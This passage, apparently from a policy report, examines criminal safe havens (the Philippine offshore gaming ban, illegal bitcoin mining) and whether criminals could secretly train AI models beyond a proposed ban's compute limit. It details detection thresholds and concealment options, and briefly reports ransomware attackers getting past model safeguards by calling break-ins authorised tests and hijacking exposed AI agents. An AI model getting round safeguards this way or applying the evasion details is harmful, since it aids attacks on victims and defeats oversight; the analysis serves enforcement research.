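*Republic Act No. 12312* (Congress of the Philippines, 2025) covers people who help operators as well as the operators themselves. It is a crime to lease operators a building, register a company to hide their business, or give them false identity papers. A first offence carries six to eight years in prison. Officials who break the law receive the maximum penalty, lose their pensions and are permanently barred from public office. The state can confiscate the buildings, and courts can order forfeiture without waiting for a criminal conviction.

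The Act may also close a gap in the executive order, which exempted online games run from licensed casinos. The Act's definition of offshore gaming has no such exemption.

### What the ban ended

The ban closed what remained of the legal industry. The number of licensed companies had already fallen by roughly four fifths since 2019, mostly because of the pandemic and stricter rules. The last licences lapsed by the deadline, and Island Cove, a large hub in Cavite province, shut a month early.

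The state gave up licence fees worth about $90 million in 2023. Landlords had more to lose, as a property consultancy estimated in 2022 that the industry's complete exit would cost them 18.9 billion pesos a year in office rent. About 28,000 Filipinos also stood to lose their jobs, and both the order and the Act require the government to help them find new ones.

Foreign workers in the industry had to leave the country. The Chinese embassy says the two countries have sent more than 2,600 suspects back to China since 2023, though this includes people sent back before the ban. The most recent flight, on 6 November 2026, carried 115 people police had arrested the month before, according to Daily Tribune's *115 Chinese deported in POGO crackdown* (2026).

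There is little good evidence that the ban reduced fraud. Police said reports of text-message scams fell from 20 in May 2024 to two in July, but those numbers are tiny and licensed operators still had five months to close.

### Operators who stayed or moved

Some operators began moving before the deadline. In August 2024 police raided a resort near Cebu, in the central Philippines, after three Indonesians escaped and alerted their embassy. Police found 169 foreigners there and believed some had come from the hubs in Bamban and Porac. Others apparently went abroad. Reports from Sri Lanka in 2026 described thousands of former POGO workers taking jobs in illegal gaming there, some of them from the Philippines.

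Large illegal sites also survived in the Philippines. In February 2025, weeks after the deadline, police arrested more than 450 people at one scam centre. On 2 October 2026 they raided two sites in the far southern province of Zamboanga Sibugay and arrested 244 foreigners. The immigration bureau called this the largest POGO raid of the year (Laqui and Agence France Presse, 2026, *244 'mostly Chinese' workers arrested in largest 2026 POGO bust*).

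The justice department says that most operations are now small. On 22 October one of its undersecretaries said that some occupied a house or even a single room, and that the workers were mostly Chinese, whereas the old compounds had drawn workers from many countries (Barrita, 2026, *Mga Pogo nagpadayon pa*). His description may be true of most sites, but twelve days later police found 166 foreigners, 138 of them Indonesian, in a tower block in Pasay, Metro Manila.

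The Pasay site had little to do with gambling. Scammers told victims that a courier had intercepted a parcel of drugs linked to them, then used live video from a replica of an Indonesian police station to convince them they were under criminal investigation. Three Indonesians had complained that their bosses confiscated their passports and forced them to work, according to Daily Tribune's *166 foreign nationals rescued in Pasay parcel scam hub raid* (2026). Fraud and forced labour were crimes long before 2024, so ending gaming licences had little effect on a gang that never wanted one.

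The government may also have made recruitment easier in January 2026, when it began letting Chinese tourists stay for 14 days without a visa. Of the foreigners found in Zamboanga Sibugay, 81 had entered that way. The president's office has asked the foreign ministry to review the scheme, according to *Philippines to Review Chinese Visa-Free Entry Over POGO Concerns* (Tupikova, 2026). The justice department has not yet recommended ending it, because the country wants Chinese tourists.

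Deportations have outpaced prosecutions. *NBI to deport 101 foreigners after Zamboanga Sibugay raids* (Damicog, 2026) reports that ten days after the raids, prosecutors had charged nine of the 259 people rounded up. The authorities were preparing to deport 101 and holding 51 as possible witnesses. More charges may follow, but deporting workers quickly can remove people who could identify the owners or any officials who protected them. Investigators are still examining whether officials were involved.

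### Why this government could act

The police could already enter these compounds in 2023, when they first raided Bamban. Marcos was president then too, and said he would need a "good reason" to ban the whole industry. The main change over the next year was in his willingness to act.

The Senate hearings probably did the most to turn the government against the industry. They publicized the case of Alice Guo, a mayor with a false identity and a gaming compound next to her office, and the scandal made the industry hard to defend. Marcos announced the ban amid growing public anger over the case, according to TRT World. The state broadcaster, PTV News, similarly wrote of "snowballing calls" for a ban in *PBBM orders immediate ban of POGOs, IGLs, other offshore gaming ops*. Senators could publicly investigate Guo, a local ally of the industry, and the ombudsman and courts could then punish her.

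By then, the Philippines also had little to lose by closing the industry. It was a small part of the economy even at its peak, whereas Cambodia's scams may earn more than that country's largest legal export. China had wanted the Philippine industry closed for years, so no powerful foreign government was likely to object. The timing of the ban may have mattered as much as the hearings, since the government had refused to close the industry in 2019, when it employed more than twice as many people and was the biggest source of demand for new offices in Manila.

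### What a licence can hide

A licence can shelter illegal work if the regulator approves a company without regularly checking what it does. PAGCOR's order to Hongsheng applied only to that company, so the people running the site could continue under another name at the same address. The ban makes this harder because a hub is now illegal whatever company runs it, so police no longer have to distinguish legal offshore gaming from illegal.

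The same problem could arise under an AI ban that allowed approved data centres to keep operating. An inspector who checked only the owner's papers and the number of chips could miss an illegal training run inside an approved building. To prevent this, the MIRI draft provides for monitoring how the chips are used.

Licensing still had some value for the police, because it gave the state a list of companies and addresses, though a poor one, and a threat to use against operators who wanted to stay legal. Since the ban, the police have had to rely more on informants and escaped workers to find the remaining sites. An illegal data centre would need few workers, so an escaped worker would be less likely to report it.

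## What does illegal cryptocurrency mining show about hidden computing?

Investigators looking for an illegal data centre could not count on escaped workers, so they would have to find the computers some other way. Bitcoin mining gives some idea of how much computing a government can fail to find or stop, because miners have run thousands of computers in countries that forbid it or on stolen electricity. Mining does not usually harm people abroad, so a country with many illegal miners is not necessarily a criminal safe haven.

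### How a mine works and what gives it away

Miners, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. Their computers check new payments, group them into a block and guess at a code that lets them add the block to a public ledger. Whoever finds the code receives new bitcoin. A single miner rarely wins, so most join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and analysts count the world total in exahashes, each a billion billion guesses.

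A mining site needs little more than a roof, a power connection and racks of machines. Miners took over an abandoned logging site in Malaysian Borneo in 2023, and more than 1,000 machines were soon roaring under its sheet-metal roof, the South China Morning Post reported. A recent machine typically draws about 3 kilowatts, so a site of that size needs about 3 megawatts. Nearly all of this power becomes heat. Neighbours can hear the fans that remove it, and a thermal camera can detect the hot roof. A mine also uses almost the same amount of power day and night, unlike homes and shops.

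A utility can look for miners who steal electricity by comparing the power going into a district with the power customers there pay for. Cables always lose some power, but a larger gap suggests that somebody has bypassed a meter. This method only detects theft, so it misses a miner who pays the bills in the name of a factory, or one who uses a private generator and may not be on the grid at all.

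### China after the 2021 ban

China had more than three quarters of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to Citi Newsroom. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share was already falling sharply before the government banned mining in June 2021. After the ban, mining worldwide fell by 38%.

The usual estimates of where miners work come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge. Mining pools can see the internet address from which each miner connects. Partner pools give the centre their totals by location, and it uses these to estimate each location's share of the world's hashrate. The table gives results from the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Figures marked with an asterisk follow from the centre's percentages.

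| Country | August 2021, exahashes a second | Share | January 2022, exahashes a second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 35.4% | 71.0 | 37.8% |
| China | 0 | 0% | 39.6* | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 21.8* | 18.1% | 24.8 | 13.2% |
| Russia | 13.6 | 11.2% | 8.7 | 4.7% |
| Iran | 3.8 | 3.1% | 0.2 | 0.1% |

China's return was even faster than the table suggests. Its recorded mining rose from zero in August to 30.5 exahashes a second in September, or 22% of the world total. The centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many of them kept mining through July and August, using virtual private networks (VPNs) or similar services to hide behind foreign internet addresses, and switched to addresses inside China once they felt safer.

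The centre's world total also supports this, because it rose by only about 16 exahashes a second between August and September, roughly half of China's apparent gain. Unless a lot of equipment elsewhere shut down that month, the August figures must have placed the rest of that computing in other countries. Some Chinese machines had therefore probably never left the country, although researchers took the partial recovery of world mining in July and August as a sign that Chinese machines were running again overseas.

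The method therefore works poorly during sudden changes, when a government enforcing a ban would most need it. It probably works better in calmer periods. A distant VPN server slows a miner's connection, and a miner who reports a block late may lose the reward, so miners have a financial reason to choose a server nearby. Even so, the estimates put 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, two countries where the centre knows of no significant mining. The data came from only four pools, one of which stopped reporting in November 2021. Three of the four began in China, so they may have had proportionally more Chinese customers than other pools, which would make China's share look too high. Chinese miners who were still using foreign addresses would have the opposite effect.

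More recent evidence also points to a large hidden industry. The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) cites data from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, showing that China had 14% of world mining at the end of October 2025, the third-largest share. Equipment sales provide a separate check. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Canaan is only one company, and some buyers may have taken their machines abroad, but an increase that large is hard to explain if few people in China were mining.

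The whole bitcoin network was expected to use about 204 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos' Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025). If Chinese machines were about as efficient as the average, their 14% share of the network would draw a constant 3.3 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

China has capable police and controls its territory, so incapacity can explain only part of the illegal mining there. Small, scattered sites and off-grid power make miners harder to find. But companies also mined, in energy-rich provinces where a boom in data centres had made computing sites common. Local officials there may have welcomed buyers for spare electricity. It is uncertain whether they knowingly allowed mining, and the government may simply have had higher priorities for its police.

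### Kazakhstan, Iran and Thailand

Many of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan for its electricity, which soon ran short. Power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to stop temporarily. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Yet Kazakhstan's hashrate in January was only 9% below its October peak and higher than in August. Its share of world mining fell mainly because mining grew faster in other countries. The crackdown was new, so the January figure is little evidence of how well it eventually worked, but it does suggest that miners can tolerate an unreliable electricity supply.

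Iran's recorded hashrate fell by 94% between August 2021 and January 2022. Miners may have shut down or left, or they may have learned to hide their location, as miners in China had. The Cambridge method cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the fall is weak evidence that mining in Iran ended.

In 2025, Thai investigators broke up three networks that mined cryptocurrency with stolen electricity and seized more than 6,390 machines, according to the Department of Special Investigation. The networks had cost the provincial electricity authority over 953 million baht, or roughly $29 million. If each machine drew 3 kilowatts and the power was worth about 4 baht per kilowatt-hour, the loss implies that the machines had run for an average of almost a year and a half. The true time was shorter if the loss figure includes penalties or other damage.

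The Department of Special Investigation reported that one network had divided 1,788 machines among three warehouses, some apparently abandoned, in Samut Sakhon province near Bangkok. Together the machines would have used about 5 megawatts. The investigators also found evidence that state officials had helped the miners, and passed two case files to the national anti-corruption commission. Much as in the Philippine compounds, a national agency was willing to act while some officials were apparently protecting the business. Help from officials might also explain how the theft grew so large, although the evidence against them has yet to be tested in court.

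### How Laos came to sell power to miners

Laos invited miners in when it had more dams than it could use and owed a great deal of money for them. On 9 September 2021, less than three months after China's ban, the prime minister's office authorised six companies to mine and trade cryptocurrency in a pilot programme, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Fifteen companies eventually received licences. The rules required each business to be wholly Lao-owned, deposit $5 million with the central bank and use at least 10 megawatts from the state utility, Blockworks reported.

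The government of Laos expected about $180 million from cryptocurrency mining in 2022. Then the price of bitcoin collapsed, and some miners fell about $20 million behind on their payments. The government cut the debt in half. By 2024 mining used more than a third of the country's electricity output, and in dry seasons Laos had to import power at twice the price it received for exports.

In 2025 the deputy energy minister said Laos was considering cutting off the miners' electricity by early 2026, because they created few jobs and brought little benefit. He wanted the power to go to more useful industries, including AI data centres. DW sees this shift, along with a crackdown in Malaysia, as a sign that the region is becoming more sceptical of mining. But Laos tolerated the mines for several years while villages were losing power. A researcher quoted by the Pulitzer Center said people with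 government connections had gained most, because only they could get permits.

### Prince Group's mines

American prosecutors say that Warp Data, one of the licensed companies, belonged to Prince Group, the Cambodian conglomerate they accuse of running scam compounds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, used money from scams to fund Warp Data, its subsidiary in Texas and a Chinese mining operation called Lubian. The department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), which seeks forfeiture of Chen's bitcoin, says Lubian also had sites in Iran. The U.S. Treasury says Wei Qianjiang oversaw Warp Data and that the company sent large amounts of bitcoin to wallets Chen controlled.

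Mining is useful to money launderers because a newly minted coin has no history for investigators to trace. A criminal can spend stolen money on machines and electricity and receive coins that have never belonged to a victim. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". A shell company that also paid for a Picasso sent Warp Data more than $60 million between November 2022 and March 2023.

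Prosecutors say the group also mixed other bitcoin with the mined coins. Newly mined coins normally make up more than 80% to 90% of what a mining operation's addresses receive, but they made up 30% at Lubian's addresses. In one series of transfers, bitcoin from an exchange arrived in almost the same amounts and at almost the same times as payments from a mining pool, so that all of it would look mined.

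Lubian was for a time the sixth-largest bitcoin mining operation in the world, according to the indictment. According to the complaint, one of Lubian's addresses received about 11,116 newly mined bitcoin between late April and late December 2020. At the rewards then in force, miners worldwide earned about 238,000 in that period, so that address alone received nearly 5% of the total, which makes the ranking plausible.

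On 29 December 2020 hackers took 127,272 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, from Lubian in about two hours, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*. Over the following years Chen and his company sent some 1,500 messages offering the hackers a reward for returning the coins. The number stolen is almost identical to the 127,271 bitcoin that the United States claimed in October 2025. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre has accused the United States of carrying out the hack.

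Chen's lawyers asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss the forfeiture claim. They say many of the allegations are false and that prosecutors can't connect the bitcoin to any crime. Chen claims the coins as his own, so the dispute is mainly about where the money came from. The prosecutors' evidence on that is incomplete, because the transfers they describe in detail account for just under half of the bitcoin. Much of that amount was mined, so they would still need to prove that stolen money paid for the mining.

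Other parties are also claiming the bitcoin. Some litigants say a mine in Iran connected to Chen was tied to Iranian terror networks, according to The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans*. This is unproven, and anyone seeking a share of the coins may have a financial reason to allege it.

If the American account is right, Prince Group is the closest known case of a criminal group owning industrial-scale computing, and it had little need to hide the machines. Laos licensed Warp Data, and the address that received Lubian's coins got them in 2020, before China banned mining. The group allegedly concealed where its money came from and who the real owner was. The Lao rule on local ownership evidently gave little protection, and at least one other licensed company was a joint venture with Thai investors. Neither American court document accuses Lao officials of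 knowing where Warp Data's money came from.

### Could criminals train an AI model the same way?

A criminal group with Prince Group's money could afford a training cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the $60 million that Warp Data received would buy around 1,900. Running at half their rated speed, those chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days. The chips would be harder to buy under an AI ban, however.

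The cluster's electricity use would not be unusual either. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 4,000 in the earlier example would need nearly 3 megawatts, or perhaps 5 or 6 including cooling and other equipment. The machines in the three Thai warehouses used about as much, and a licensed Lao mine had to use more. A utility that overlooks a mine of that size, or has officials who protect it, could overlook the cluster too.

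Bitcoin mining machines would be useless for training AI. Their chips can perform only the calculation that bitcoin requires, whereas training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Some other cryptocurrencies could be mined with graphics cards, which can do that work, but ordinary cards have too little memory and connect to each other too slowly to replace H100s well. A group that took over a bitcoin mine could keep the building, the electrical transformers and the power contract, but it would need new chips and networking equipment, and probably better cooling. An AI ban could therefore restrict the sale of AI chips and leave mining machines alone.

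Training is also much harder to split up than mining. Each mining machine guesses independently, so a thousand machines in a thousand houses earn about as much as a thousand in one warehouse. In a large training run, the chips have to combine their results repeatedly, and a slow connection leaves all of them waiting. Developers therefore put the chips close together and join them with very fast links. Some methods train across several sites by combining results less often, but they do not make it practical to scatter a frontier training run among ordinary houses. Police would have fewer sites to find than they do with miners, and closing one could stop the whole run.

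Power cuts can delay a training run without preventing it from finishing. A miner whose power fails loses only the income from that period. A training run also loses any work done since it last saved its progress, and expensive chips sit idle. These losses would be a serious problem for a company racing to finish a very large model. But if the 4,000 H100s had power for only half of each day and saved their progress regularly, they would pass 10^24 operations in about twelve days instead of six.

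AI training would be easier to hide than bitcoin mining in one respect. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from bitcoin's public ledger, so outsiders could see that mining had recovered within months of China's ban, even though they were wrong about where it was happening. Miners also have to connect to a pool or to the bitcoin network to be paid. A training run need not send anything outside the building until it is finished, and it has no public ledger, so investigators would have no running total they could use to detect that a large amount of computing was missing from their records.

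An AI ban would also have to work much better than China's mining ban, which cut the country's share of world mining from three quarters to 14%. That is a real success if the aim is to save electricity or limit financial risk. But China's remaining miners probably use enough power to run about 600 clusters of 4,000 H100s, and someone with just one of those clusters could break the AI ban within a week.

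## Could a frontier AI model be trained in a criminal safe haven?

A successful ransomware gang could probably afford enough hardware to break the MIRI draft's limit on AI training. Matching the leading AI companies would cost hundreds of times as much, more than almost any criminal group could afford. The smaller project would also be much easier to hide.

### What a training run would cost

The earlier formula for total FLOP also gives the number of chips a run needs. An H100 that achieves 40% of its rated 990 trillion operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. This section assumes 40% rather than the 50% used in earlier sections because a criminal group would probably run its chips less efficiently than a large company.

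Suppose also that each chip costs $31,000, roughly the price implied by Scher and colleagues, and needs 1.3 kilowatts. About half of that power goes to the chip itself and the rest to servers, networking and cooling.

| Training run | H100s needed | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (the draft's limit for post-training) | 33 | 0.04 MW | $1 million |
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit for any training) | 325 | 0.4 MW | $10 million |
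| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4 MW | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 42 MW | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 162,000 | 211 MW | $5 billion |

Even the largest of these runs is probably below today's frontier. The computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the trend has continued, the largest runs now exceed 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 325,000 H100s and $10 billion. Companies use newer chips that provide more computing per dollar, so their costs would be lower.

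The table leaves out the building, the staff, early experiments and failed runs, which together could cost more than the chips. Smugglers would also charge more than the list price. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 90 days of electricity would cost only about 1% as much as the chips.

A group could spend less by letting the run take a year. It could then reach 10^24 FLOP with about 80 chips, which would cost $2.5 million and draw 0.1 megawatts. But police, rivals or a change of government would have four times as long to interrupt the run.

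### Who could pay for it

In November 2026, Ukrainian police broke up a gang that had posed as IT support staff and extorted $40.5 million, four times the price of the chips for a training run at the draft's limit. LockBit's leader allegedly extorted at least $100 million. Groups that extort this much could afford such a run even if the full project cost several times as much as the chips.

The chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, however, would have cost more than the entire 2025 income of all the world's ransomware gangs. Victims paid the gangs about $820 million that year, according to *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026).

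Scammers have more money. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026) reports that they took at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that the total could exceed $17 billion once analysts identify more of their addresses. Burns Koven (2026) gave the higher figure in testimony to the US Senate, but both sources rely on Chainalysis, so neither independently confirms the other. The money was also divided among many separate groups.

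Prince Group is the clearest exception. The United States claimed bitcoin worth about $15 billion from its chairman, enough to buy three times the chips needed for the largest run in the table. The criminal business apparently once held that much money, though it no longer controls those coins.

### Chips, engineers, power and time

Under an AI ban, chips would be harder to get than money because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and halt production at any factory they could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for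 frontier chips is infeasible today.

The weakness is the chips that companies have already sold. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A training run at the draft's limit would need about one in 3,000 of these untraced chips, while a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need one in six.

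Most of these missing chips may not be for sale, but a black market exists. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A buyer who wanted a few hundred might attract little attention, but someone collecting tens of thousands would have to deal with many sellers, some of whom could be undercover police. Scher and colleagues propose such sting operations and monitoring the chip repair trade.

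Finding engineers is the next obstacle. A training run at the limit could follow published methods, so it would not need the world's best researchers, but it would need people who can keep hundreds of chips working together for months. Scam compounds fill many of their jobs by force, but that would work poorly here because a captive engineer could ruin a run in ways the guards would not recognise. A ban might make willing recruits easier to find, because it would put some researchers out of work.

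Every recruit could also become an informer. Whistleblower programmes could reveal secret projects, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), but their effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal they remain. A team of twenty well-paid people in a guarded enclave would be much harder to penetrate than a company of thousands.

Power would hardly limit a small run, since illegal bitcoin miners have used far more. Diesel generators could also supply it, burning about 2,500 litres a day (assuming a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour), or roughly one road tanker every two weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100 times as much fuel, so its owners would almost certainly need a grid connection instead. Somebody at the power company, and probably in the government, would then know about the site.

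The owners would also need lasting protection, because a site for a frontier run might take years to build, and they would have to equip it and run experiments before the 90 days began. Some havens have been stable for that long. The families in Kokang held their district for 14 years, but then lost it within three months. Data centre owners who lost their protector might lose everything they had invested, whereas a ransomware crew can rent new servers elsewhere.

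Once the chips arrived, a militia commander or minister who knew that the owners could not easily move $1 billion of equipment could also keep raising the price of protection, or take the equipment. This danger is much smaller for a few containers of chips, which the owners could load onto trucks.

Finally, most criminal businesses want money quickly. A scammer can collect from a victim within weeks, but an AI model earns nothing until it is finished, and then it soon loses value. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a rival could match a $10 million model one year later for about $3.3 million.

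### Why train a model at all?

Criminals can already get capable AI without training it, and prices on illicit markets suggest that selling a model to other criminals would not cover the cost of training one. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that Russian researchers studied services that claim to offer "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. Leaked code from one service showed that it ran an ordinary public model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, but only about 200 had paid. Even if each of them had paid $700 once, the service would have earned about $140,000, a small fraction of the cost of a training run at the draft's limit.

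Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox, another service of this kind, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports its creator's claim that it uses custom-built models on its own servers, which would have made it a counterexample. Sellers evidently think that an independent model would attract customers, but they have found it cheaper to claim to have one than to build one.

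More capable criminals use the leading companies' models directly. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos recovered files from the group behind Aur0ra ransomware, whose members apparently speak Russian. The group had used models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, as well as the coding assistant Cursor. The AI agents mapped victims' networks, searched for passwords and sometimes gained control of the systems that manage user accounts. The attackers got around the models' safeguards by describing the break-ins as authorised security tests. People still handled the initial break-in and deployed the ransomware.

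Other criminals make somebody else pay for the AI. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. An attacker's program instructed it to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Hijacking a model also keeps attackers anonymous and helps them avoid account bans, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Google has also reported thefts of access to paid AI services and cloud computing, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes brokers on criminal forums who sell access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

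These criminals have stolen access to a model, but the company still holds its weights. If the company notices the misuse, it can cut them off and keep a record of what they asked, which gives criminals a reason to want their own model.

Public models meet most of that need. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately and remove its safeguards. Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. Kommersant cites researchers who estimate that public models match closed ones at cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months. For most criminals, waiting a year for a public model would make more sense than spending $10 million.

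A group that wanted a model better suited to fraud or hacking could adapt a public one with far less computing than it would need to build its own. Criminals seeking profit are therefore much more likely to break the post-training rule than to train a large model from scratch.

They could also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This method, known as distillation, makes development faster and cheaper. Google found one attempt that involved more than 100,000 prompts, but it attributes the copying attempts it saw in 2025 to companies and researchers. That year it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

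This evidence comes from a world without an AI ban, and a ban would change the incentives. Companies would stop releasing better public models, so criminals could no longer get a better model by waiting a year. Defenders would have time to prepare for the models that already existed. A group that trained a model beyond the limit might then have something nobody could legally sell, which could be worth far more than another chatbot is now.

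Developers who thought a ban was mistaken, or investors who expected to profit from breaking it, could also pay a criminal host for protection without being fraudsters themselves. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, similarly expected AI companies to avoid regulation by spreading their ownership, data and computing across countries, as money launderers do with shell companies. His comparison works well for a finished model, which someone can copy and move like money. It works less well for a large training site, although he expected AI to need fewer resources over time.

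### What outsiders could detect

Cooling equipment is often the best sign of a data centre in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual.

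Smaller sites look more ordinary. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with air conditioning like that on many shops and offices, so the 325 chips for a run at the draft's limit could go into four containers.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that their estimate assumes nobody is trying to hide. They do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

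Satellites might not reveal a site drawing just under 10 megawatts. Under the assumptions used for the cost table, such a site could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is 24 times the draft's limit and more than enough to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The chips would cost about $240 million, so few criminal groups could afford them.

Other methods depend more on the host state:

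| Method | What it can add | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Reliable detection above about 10 MW | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | Closer views, but still only of the outside | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that barely changes between day and night | Cooperation from the power company |
| Inspection | Confirmation of what is inside | Permission and safe entry |

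A complicit government could block every source of evidence except satellite images. A government without control of the area might welcome surveillance flights but have no electricity records to share, because a militia runs the generators. A neighbouring country that supplies the power, as Thailand did for compounds in Myanmar, might have better records than the host country.

Electricity records would still be hard to interpret. A data centre drawing 10 megawatts resembles a bitcoin mine or a factory that runs around the clock. One drawing 0.4 megawatts would be among a very large number of ordinary commercial customers. A scam compound would provide good cover, since it already has guards, generators, air conditioning and rooms full of computers.

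Baker and colleagues use satellite images only to supplement intelligence work, interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring of the chips. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they do not apply to a run with 325 chips. Spreading hardware over several sites would weaken any method that depends on a site's size. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

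Outsiders would therefore have the best chance of discovering a small run before the chips reached the haven. After that, they would depend mainly on informers and luck, unless the host was willing to search.

### Cheaper training

The main reason to doubt that frontier models will stay out of reach is that the compute needed to train a given model is falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years. The chips needed would then cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, even if the price per chip stayed the same. They would fit in a few containers, whereas today they would need a site that satellites can easily find.

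Progress could also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of seven, or about two years of normal progress. The draft's restrictions on research would slow the decline in computing needs if they worked, but a haven that could shelter a few hundred chips could also shelter a few researchers looking for cheaper methods. The researchers would need less equipment than a large training run and would be even harder to find.

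Lowering the legal limit as methods improved would keep dangerous models illegal but would not make hidden sites easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, searches for them will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known data centres does.

A higher limit would be harder to break from a haven. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose absolute limits range from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP. Breaking the highest limit within 90 days would take about 325,000 H100s, so hardly any group in a haven could do it. But that limit would also allow everyone else to train far more powerful models.

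### A rich patron or a sponsoring host

A backer with $1 billion could solve the shortage of money but would still have to collect 32,500 chips, hire specialists and trust a militia or a corrupt minister with the investment. Such a backer might do better to finance several small training runs, or to pay for research that made one small run more effective.

A host state that sponsored the project would make a much greater difference. It could supply electricity, recruit engineers openly, close its airspace and guard the site with its army. The owners would no longer have to worry about a police raid, though they might lose control of the model to the government.

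North Korea shows how much money a state can raise through crime. Its hackers stole roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen that year, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). That would buy 65,000 H100s, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, if North Korea could get the chips and was willing to give up whatever else the money pays for. Chip controls would probably be a greater obstacle than the price.

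A government might also ignore a small site at first and sponsor it later. Russian intelligence officers have used hackers whom their state declined to arrest. If a group in a haven produced a valuable model, its protectors would have a reason to give it more electricity and chips, or to take it over. Other countries would then be dealing with a state AI programme.

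## What does international law allow when a host state does not act?

International law mainly governs relations between states, so a government that wants to coerce a host state usually has to show that the host itself did something wrong, not just that a crime took place on its territory. The government can argue that the criminals' conduct legally counts as the host's own, or that the host broke a separate duty by failing to stop them. Either argument may work against a complicit host, but a host that was unable to stop the criminals may have broken no rule.

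### When private conduct counts as the state's own

The relevant rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. A state is responsible for what its officials do, from ministers to local police, and for what private bodies do when they use governmental powers its law gives them. This holds even if they disobey orders, provided they are acting in an official capacity, according to *Scenario 14* in the online cyber law guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

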